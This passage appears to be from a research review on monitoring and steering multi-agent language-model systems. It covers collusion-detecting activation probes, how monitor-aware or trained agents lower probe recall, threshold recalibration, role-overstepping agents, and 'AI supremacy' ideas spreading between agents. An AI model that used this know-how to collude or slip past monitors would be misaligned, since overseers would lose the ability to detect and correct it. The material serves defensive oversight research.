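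In *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations*, Das, Ponde and colleagues (2026) also warned colluders that a probe was monitoring them. In this follow-up study, which Rose and colleagues cite, the ranking largely held, but recall at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

### Lower scores in the same order

An equal fall in every agent's score can reduce a monitor's recall substantially, as an invented example shows. Suppose the scores of honest agents and colluders follow bell curves with means of 0 and 3.4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms and 86% recall. If every agent then learns of the monitor and all scores fall by 0.8, the colluders' mean drops to 2.6 and recall drops to 61%. False alarms fall to about 0.1%, and the AUROC stays the same.

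| Scores | Threshold | Recall | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.33 | 86% | 1.0% | 0.992 |
| All 0.8 lower | 2.33 | 61% | 0.1% | 0.992 |
| All 0.8 lower | 1.53 | 86% | 1.0% | 0.992 |
| Honest 0.8 lower, colluders 1.2 lower | 2.33 | 45% | 0.1% | 0.983 |
| Honest 0.8 lower, colluders 1.2 lower | 1.53 | 75% | 1.0% | 0.983 |

If all scores fall equally, lowering the threshold by the same amount recovers the whole loss, but it recovers only part if colluders' scores fall further than honest agents' scores. In that second case, the AUROC falls only from 0.992 to 0.983, while the best available recall falls from 86% to 75%.

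The committee results resemble this example. Mohsin and Rahman attribute most of the loss to a downward shift in all scores and say that resetting the threshold recovers much of it. They don't give the recall after the reset, so it is unclear how much of the loss is permanent, or whether that share is larger when colluders try to evade the monitor.

The reason the scores fell is also unclear. Concealment could explain some of the drop, but scores also fell for honest agents, which had nothing to conceal. The probe is highly sensitive to the contents of an agent's prompt, so adding the warning may have shifted the activations regardless of how the agents responded to it. Researchers could test this by giving some committees an unrelated notice of similar length, such as one about the meeting schedule. If scores fell as much, an operator would have to recalibrate the probe after any substantial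 change to the prompt, whether or not it mentioned a monitor.

### Comparing agents with each other

The choice of group score also affects how much damage a common shift does. In the informed test, Mohsin and Rahman used a score that compares each agent with fixed models of honest and colluding agents:

evidence = log(likelihood of the score if colluding) − log(likelihood if honest)

They add up the evidence from every agent whose evidence is positive. With the curves in the example, an agent with score x contributes 3.4x − 5.78. If the average colluder's score falls by 0.8, its contribution falls from 5.78 to 3.06. The monitor then loses nearly half its evidence, even though the colluder still differs just as much from its honest colleagues.

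A score based on differences between agents would avoid this, because a shift common to the whole group cancels out. Mohsin and Rahman tested one that compares the average of the suspected agents with the average of the rest. In the ordinary committees, it caught 76% of attempts, compared with 85% for the evidence score. They don't report how it did with informed agents.

An experiment by Rose and colleagues suggests that differences between agents can shrink too. They trained probes on committees and applied them to new tasks, such as code review and a card game with secret signals. In the new tasks, they told every Qwen3-32B agent that it was being evaluated. This warning was weaker than those in the other two studies because it didn't mention activations. The agents still colluded. The table gives the average AUROC across the new tasks for five ways of scoring the group.

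| Group score | Agents not told | Agents told |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two highest agent scores minus average of the other two | 0.893 | 0.819 |
| Classifier using the spread and average of the agent scores | 0.886 | 0.834 |
| Highest agent score | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Classifier using all agents' activations, ordered by score | 0.846 | 0.779 |
| Average similarity between agents' activations | 0.552 | 0.660 |

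The score in the first row fell the most, by 0.074, even though a shift common to all four agents cannot change it. If the fall is real, the suspicious agents' scores must have moved closer to the others' or become noisier.

The drop of 0.074 may be due to chance. The original version of each new task, apart from the card game, had only six runs with collusion and six without. If the new version was the same size, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of roughly 0.05. Four of the five scores fell together, but this is little extra evidence because all five come from the same runs. Rose and colleagues describe the experiment as small and report no recall for it, so it is unknown how many colluding groups a fixed alarm would have missed.

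### Resetting the threshold

An operator can reset the threshold using only harmless runs, as with a move to a new task. The agents in those runs must know as much about the monitor as they do in deployment, because being told about the monitor also changes honest agents' scores.

The operator also needs enough of these runs. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out the minimum for an operator who wants to be confident that the true false-alarm rate stays within a limit:

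m ≥ log(δ) ÷ log(1 − α)

Here m is the number of independent harmless cases, α is the limit and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. With δ at 5%, a 5% limit needs 59 cases, a 1% limit needs 299 and a 0.1% limit needs 2,995. Repeating one scenario many times does not produce that many independent cases.

A good monitor needs more than the minimum of 299 harmless cases. With exactly 299, the operator has to set the threshold at the highest harmless score. In the example before the warning, that would typically be about 2.83 instead of the ideal 2.33, and recall would be about 72% instead of 86%. More cases allow a threshold closer to the ideal. Mohsin and Rahman use a less demanding rule that works with 99 harmless episodes at a 1% limit, but it controls the false-alarm rate only on average, so the rate at any particular threshold may exceed the limit.

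The cases must be whole episodes if the operator counts false alarms by the episode. Gao points out that small error rates add up when a monitor has many chances to raise an alarm. If five agents each write four messages, the monitor has 20 chances. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per message, about 18% of harmless episodes would trigger an alarm if the errors were independent.

Monitoring thresholds can fail to carry over from calibration to test cases even when agents haven't been told they are monitored. Gao monitored a small Qwen model working with tools whose output contained hidden instructions. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases with unsafe behaviour at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Another set of tasks had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few to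 support even a 10% limit on false alarms, so the procedure set no threshold.

If the operator uses live traffic as the harmless set, it may also contain unnoticed collusion. In the example, if 1% of the calibration runs involved collusion, those runs would fill much of the top of the ranking. The operator would then set the threshold at about 2.78, and recall would fall to 73%. Running separate test committees with honest prompts avoids this, provided that the agents in them behave like honest agents in deployment.

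### Agents that keep changing

Each new threshold fits the agents as they were when the operator collected the calibration runs. If a system completes 30 independent harmless episodes a day, collecting 299 takes ten days. Agents that learn more about the monitor during that time may change again before the threshold is ready.

An adjusted threshold can later turn out to be too high or too low. Suppose the operator in the example has lowered the threshold to 1.53. If scores fall by another 0.8, recall drops back to 61%. If scores return to their original level, for instance because a new version of the system prompt no longer mentions the monitor, false alarms rise to 6.3%. When only some agents know about the monitor, a threshold of 2.33 misses too many informed colluders, while 1.53 flags too many uninformed honest agents.

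An operator can notice a shift much sooner than it can properly reset the threshold. With a spread of 1, the average score of 25 known harmless runs has a standard error of 0.2, so a fall of 0.8 would be obvious. The operator could then lower the threshold by the same amount as a stopgap. This assumes that the spread is unchanged and that colluders' scores fell as much as honest agents' scores, which the operator cannot confirm from harmless runs alone.

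Rose and colleagues describe the general problem as a contest in which the operator picks a test and the agents respond in whatever way is worst for it. In the simplest version, the operator tries to minimise

risk = c₀ · (false-alarm rate) + c₁ · (miss rate)

where c₀ and c₁ are the costs of the two errors and the miss rate is the highest that the agents can bring about. Agents might also care about finishing a task, or about doing as much harm as possible before the monitor catches them, which changes the quantity they try to maximise. Rose and colleagues note that there may be no solution unless something limits how far agents can change what the monitor sees. This part of their work is theoretical, and they did not estimate such a limit for any model.

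### Training against the monitor

Neither Mohsin and Rahman nor Rose and colleagues trained agents against a monitor. Mohsin and Rahman's colluders tried to evade the monitor only because their prompt told them to, and the experiment didn't reward them for succeeding. The probe's 55% recall therefore doesn't show how well it would detect agents that had practised evading it. Optimised attacks have defeated some activation-based defences.

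Training could make the colluders' probe scores so similar to the honest agents' that no threshold would separate them well. Suppose it brought the colluders in the example to within 0.8 standard deviations of the honest agents' average. The AUROC would be about 0.71, and recall at 1% false alarms would be 6%, even with a perfectly calibrated threshold. The operator would need a new probe, which could work only if the activations still contained a usable signal. A developer could accidentally cause this problem by penalising agents during training whenever the alarm goes off, because the agents might learn to avoid setting off the alarm without giving up collusion.

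An experiment on trained agents should therefore measure recall three times: with the original threshold, with a threshold reset on honest runs of the trained agents, and with a new probe fitted to those agents. If resetting the threshold restores recall, the scores have merely shifted. If only the new probe restores it, the signal has moved to a different direction in the activations. If neither does, the operator can no longer rely on this kind of monitor for those agents.

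## Steered agents in a group that converges

Two studies from 2026 put steered agents into groups and measured whether the group's behaviour changed too. In one, steering against sycophancy had no measurable effect on how far the agents' conversations converged. In the other, steering agents back into their assigned roles made software teams faster and improved their work.

### Three agents without a task

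In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues let three copies of a model talk to each other without a topic, task or reward. In each round, the agents speak in random order. A referee model decides whether a message addresses the others, and if it does, each of them replies once. Every agent sees the latest exchanges and a selection of older ones, but receives no outside input. The authors did three main runs of 1,000 rounds for each of five models.

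To measure diversity, the researchers cut each run into intervals of ten rounds. A separate model turned the text of each interval into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. They then calculated

within-run diversity = 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁)

cross-run diversity = 1 − average of cos(eₜ in one run, eₜ in another)

where eₜ is the embedding of interval t. The first measures how far a conversation has moved from its start, and the second how much separate conversations differ. Both are 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

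The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of their messages changed little. Within-run diversity averaged only 0.192 over the last 500 rounds. A separate comparison on six Reddit questions used shorter passages and equal amounts of text. In that comparison, human discussions averaged 0.507 and the models' discussions averaged 0.367.

"Collapse" is a strong word for this convergence. Within-run diversity rose at first and then levelled off, so the conversations mostly stopped changing. A measure of the text's variety at any one time fell only slightly, from 0.716 early in the runs to 0.696 late in them. Topics narrowed more clearly, from an effective 2.4 per interval in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

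### Steering against sycophancy

Sycophancy was an obvious possible cause of the convergence, because agents that go along with whatever they have just read would pull each other towards the same ideas. Kong and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They built a steering vector from 2,000 survey questions, each with one answer that matched the user's stated view and one that did not, by averaging the difference in activations between the two answers. They then tested the vector on 300 other questions, using the log-probability of the matching answer minus that of the other as the score. Steering worked best at layer 20, with the vector scaled to length 1.

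| Steering strength | Bias score | Typical odds in favour of the matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.529 | 4.6 to 1 |
| −10 | 0.632 | 1.9 to 1 |
| −20 | 0.244 | 1.3 to 1 |

The researchers chose −10 because stronger steering increasingly disrupted the model's writing. Even at −10, the vector reduced agreement in general, including with true statements. When asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, the model began with "No" and then said that the statement was a fact and not open to disagreement.

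Three steered agents then held three conversations of 200 rounds each. Within-run diversity was 0.022 higher than with unsteered agents (p = 0.41), and cross-run diversity was 0.010 higher (p = 0.82). Neither difference is statistically significant, so a fix that removed more than half of the measured bias in one model had no detectable effect on the group's diversity.

However, the experiment had so few runs that it could have missed a useful effect. The standard error implies a 95% range of about −0.04 to +0.09 for the within-run change. Llama's diversity averaged 0.144 without any intervention in the paper's decoding experiment, so steering could have raised diversity by more than half without producing a significant result.

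The steering may also have targeted the wrong kind of agreement. The vector came from questions on which a user had stated an opinion, whereas these agents had no topic and could converge by continuing each other's themes. The paper reports the bias score only for single-model tests, so it is unclear how much less sycophantic the steered agents were after 200 rounds together.

### Convergence without peers

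The stronger evidence against sycophancy as the main cause comes from Kong and colleagues, who ran four other models alone, with each agent reading only its own earlier messages. These conversations also levelled off, and diversity within a run did not differ significantly from that in runs with three agents for any of the four models. For two of the models, separate runs were significantly more alike when the agent was alone. Convergence therefore does not require agreement between agents, though agreement could still contribute.

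The arrangement of the group did not seem to be the main cause either. Larger groups, mixtures of different models and two other frameworks for organising the conversation did not reliably restore diversity. Unrelated text inserted every 30 rounds changed the conversation only temporarily. All these conditions share a loop in which the models mostly read text that they or their peers have written.

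The researchers suggest that induction heads drive this loop. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to follow again. When the researchers replayed transcripts through Llama, the four strongest of these heads gave 21.4% of their attention to places where the most common continuation had appeared, compared with 12.9% for matched alternatives. That continuation was the model's top prediction in 61.1% of 759 cases.

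This shows that the heads promote repetition, but not that switching them off would restore diversity, and none of the 13 interventions restored it. To discourage repetition, the researchers penalised words that brought a message closer to recent ones, but cross-run diversity fell from 0.214 to 0.108. Training a Qwen model to be more diverse raised cross-run diversity only because each run degenerated into different nonsense, so a group-level measure can improve while the group becomes useless.

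### Steering agents back into their roles

In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked on a group failure that individual agents cause much more directly. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, two frameworks for writing software, each agent has a job such as chief executive, programmer or code reviewer, but agents sometimes do each other's work. For example, a reviewer that should only comment on the code may rewrite it, which can duplicate work and confuse the agents that come next.

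The method, called DRAS, uses a steering vector and a probe for each role. The vector, v, is the average change in activations when the researchers add the role instruction to the same task. The probe learns from examples in which the agent kept to its role and others in which it overstepped. Both sets include the role instruction, so the probe cannot tell them apart by detecting the instruction, as many collusion probes do. At every token, the probe estimates the probability p that the agent is overstepping, and the method applies

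h′ = h + αpv

With α set to 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, a probe estimate of 5% probability produces a push of only 0.06v, and an estimate of 90% produces 1.08v. In one example, the estimate began to rise before the reviewer started writing code, so the method could act before the violation.

Yang and colleagues prepared the vectors and probes on one software dataset and tested them on 1,200 requests for new programs from another. They steered only the roles that often overstepped. In ChatDev, these were the chief executive, the chief product officer and the code reviewer. The table gives the results for ChatDev with Qwen.

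| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Quality score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 42.67% | 0.755 | 341 s |
| Examples of good and bad conduct in the prompt | 25.92% | 0.813 | 294 s |
| A judge that orders a new reply after a violation | 15.25% | 0.811 | 461 s |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 11.50% | 0.830 | 228 s |
| Steering at constant strength | 5.92% | 0.821 | 207 s |
| Steering switched on when p passes 0.5 | 9.83% | 0.822 | 237 s |
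| DRAS | 7.75% | 0.838 | 211 s |

Across both frameworks and two models, DRAS raised quality by 10.0% to 11.1% and made teams 1.50 to 1.61 times as fast. Constant steering prevented slightly more overstepping than DRAS but sometimes produced meaningless text.

The quality score is fairly crude. It averages three measures: whether the program is free of placeholder code, whether it runs, and how similar the code's embedding is to the request's. A program could score well without doing what the user asked.

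Keeping agents in their roles may explain only part of the improvement. Without steering, tasks with overstepping had 20.75% lower quality and took 86.24% longer than the others. If overstepping caused these entire differences, reducing it from 42.67% to 7.75% of tasks would raise average quality by about 8% and make the team about 1.28 times as fast. With steering, quality actually rose by 11% and the team was 1.61 times as fast. Steering probably also helped in tasks without overstepping, perhaps by making replies shorter.

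No agent in these tests tried to draw another out of its role. A programmer might ask the reviewer to fix the code rather than review it because time is short, and the steering would then have to outweigh a reasonable-sounding request. The vector also strengthens whatever role the operator assigns. If an attacker rewrites the role instruction and the operator rebuilds the vector from it, steering would help keep the agent in a harmful role.

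### When an individual fix carries over

For small changes, the effect of a fix on a group is roughly

change in group outcome ≈ change in the trait × sensitivity of the outcome to that trait

Suppose steering reduces agents' tendency to agree by 60%, but removing that tendency entirely would reduce convergence by only 10%. The fix would then reduce convergence by about 6%, which could easily go undetected in three runs. In the software teams, the individual behavior being steered had a much larger effect on the group, because a reviewer that rewrites code creates extra work for others right away.

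Pricing also depends directly on what each agent does, which helps explain why the average price moved in the steered direction even when only one of two sellers was steered. What an agent reads sometimes matters more than how it responds. One peer that gave the correct answer protected Llama from wrong peers better than any prompt did, without changing the model.

An operator can estimate how much the group's outcome depends on a trait before building an internal fix for it. The operator can first run the agent alone to see whether the failure occurs without peers. If it doesn't, the operator can try changing the suspected trait in an easier way, such as with a prompt, and see whether the group's outcome changes. The prompt may not change the trait, so the operator has to measure both the trait and the outcome in the group.

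### Goals and traits that spread through messages

The connections between agents matter more when a persuaded agent can persuade others. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six agents working on a shared coding project. The researchers gave one agent an ideology and instructions to spread it, and let it communicate only by direct message. They counted another agent as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly advocated the ideology.

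A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, generally spread more easily. When the first agent could reach only one other, the ideology usually failed to spread beyond that agent.

A fix that stops an idea from spreading in one network can fail in another where agents have more contacts. Suppose each infected agent contacts four new agents and has a 50% chance of persuading each one. It then infects two others on average, and the idea spreads. A fix that lowers the chance to 20% reduces the average to 0.8, so the idea dies out. If each agent contacts ten others, the same fix leaves an average of two, and the idea keeps spreading.

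Agents can also change without anyone trying to convert them. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, gave models personality questionnaires before and after three-player games in which they could cooperate or betray each other. Llama-3.3-70B's agreeableness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.17 after games with ordinary players and by 0.32 after games with one malicious and one benevolent player. But gpt-oss-120b changed little, and Qwen2.5-72B became less antisocial on most measures.

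The main remedies in both studies are prompts. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-propagating ideas made agents almost immune to them. In Chang and colleagues' study, repeating the system prompt worsened Llama's loss of agreeableness (0.46), while adding statements that matched its original traits reduced the loss to 0.06. The repeated prompt described the model as a competitive game player, which may explain why it worsened the loss. The added statements came from the same collection as the questionnaire, so part of the improvement may reflect the model repeating what it had just read.

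Some indirect evidence suggests that steering could also help. A model that trains on another model's output can acquire its traits, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) cites work in which a steering vector could often approximate the acquired trait. Subtracting that vector might weaken the trait, but a trait acquired from messages rather than training may not have the same form.

AcMAS, the closest test of an internal fix on the receiving agent, steered compromised agents back towards normal activations. Its detector could barely distinguish agents that refused to collude from agents that colluded, so AcMAS might also steer many agents that had read a spreading ideology and already rejected it.
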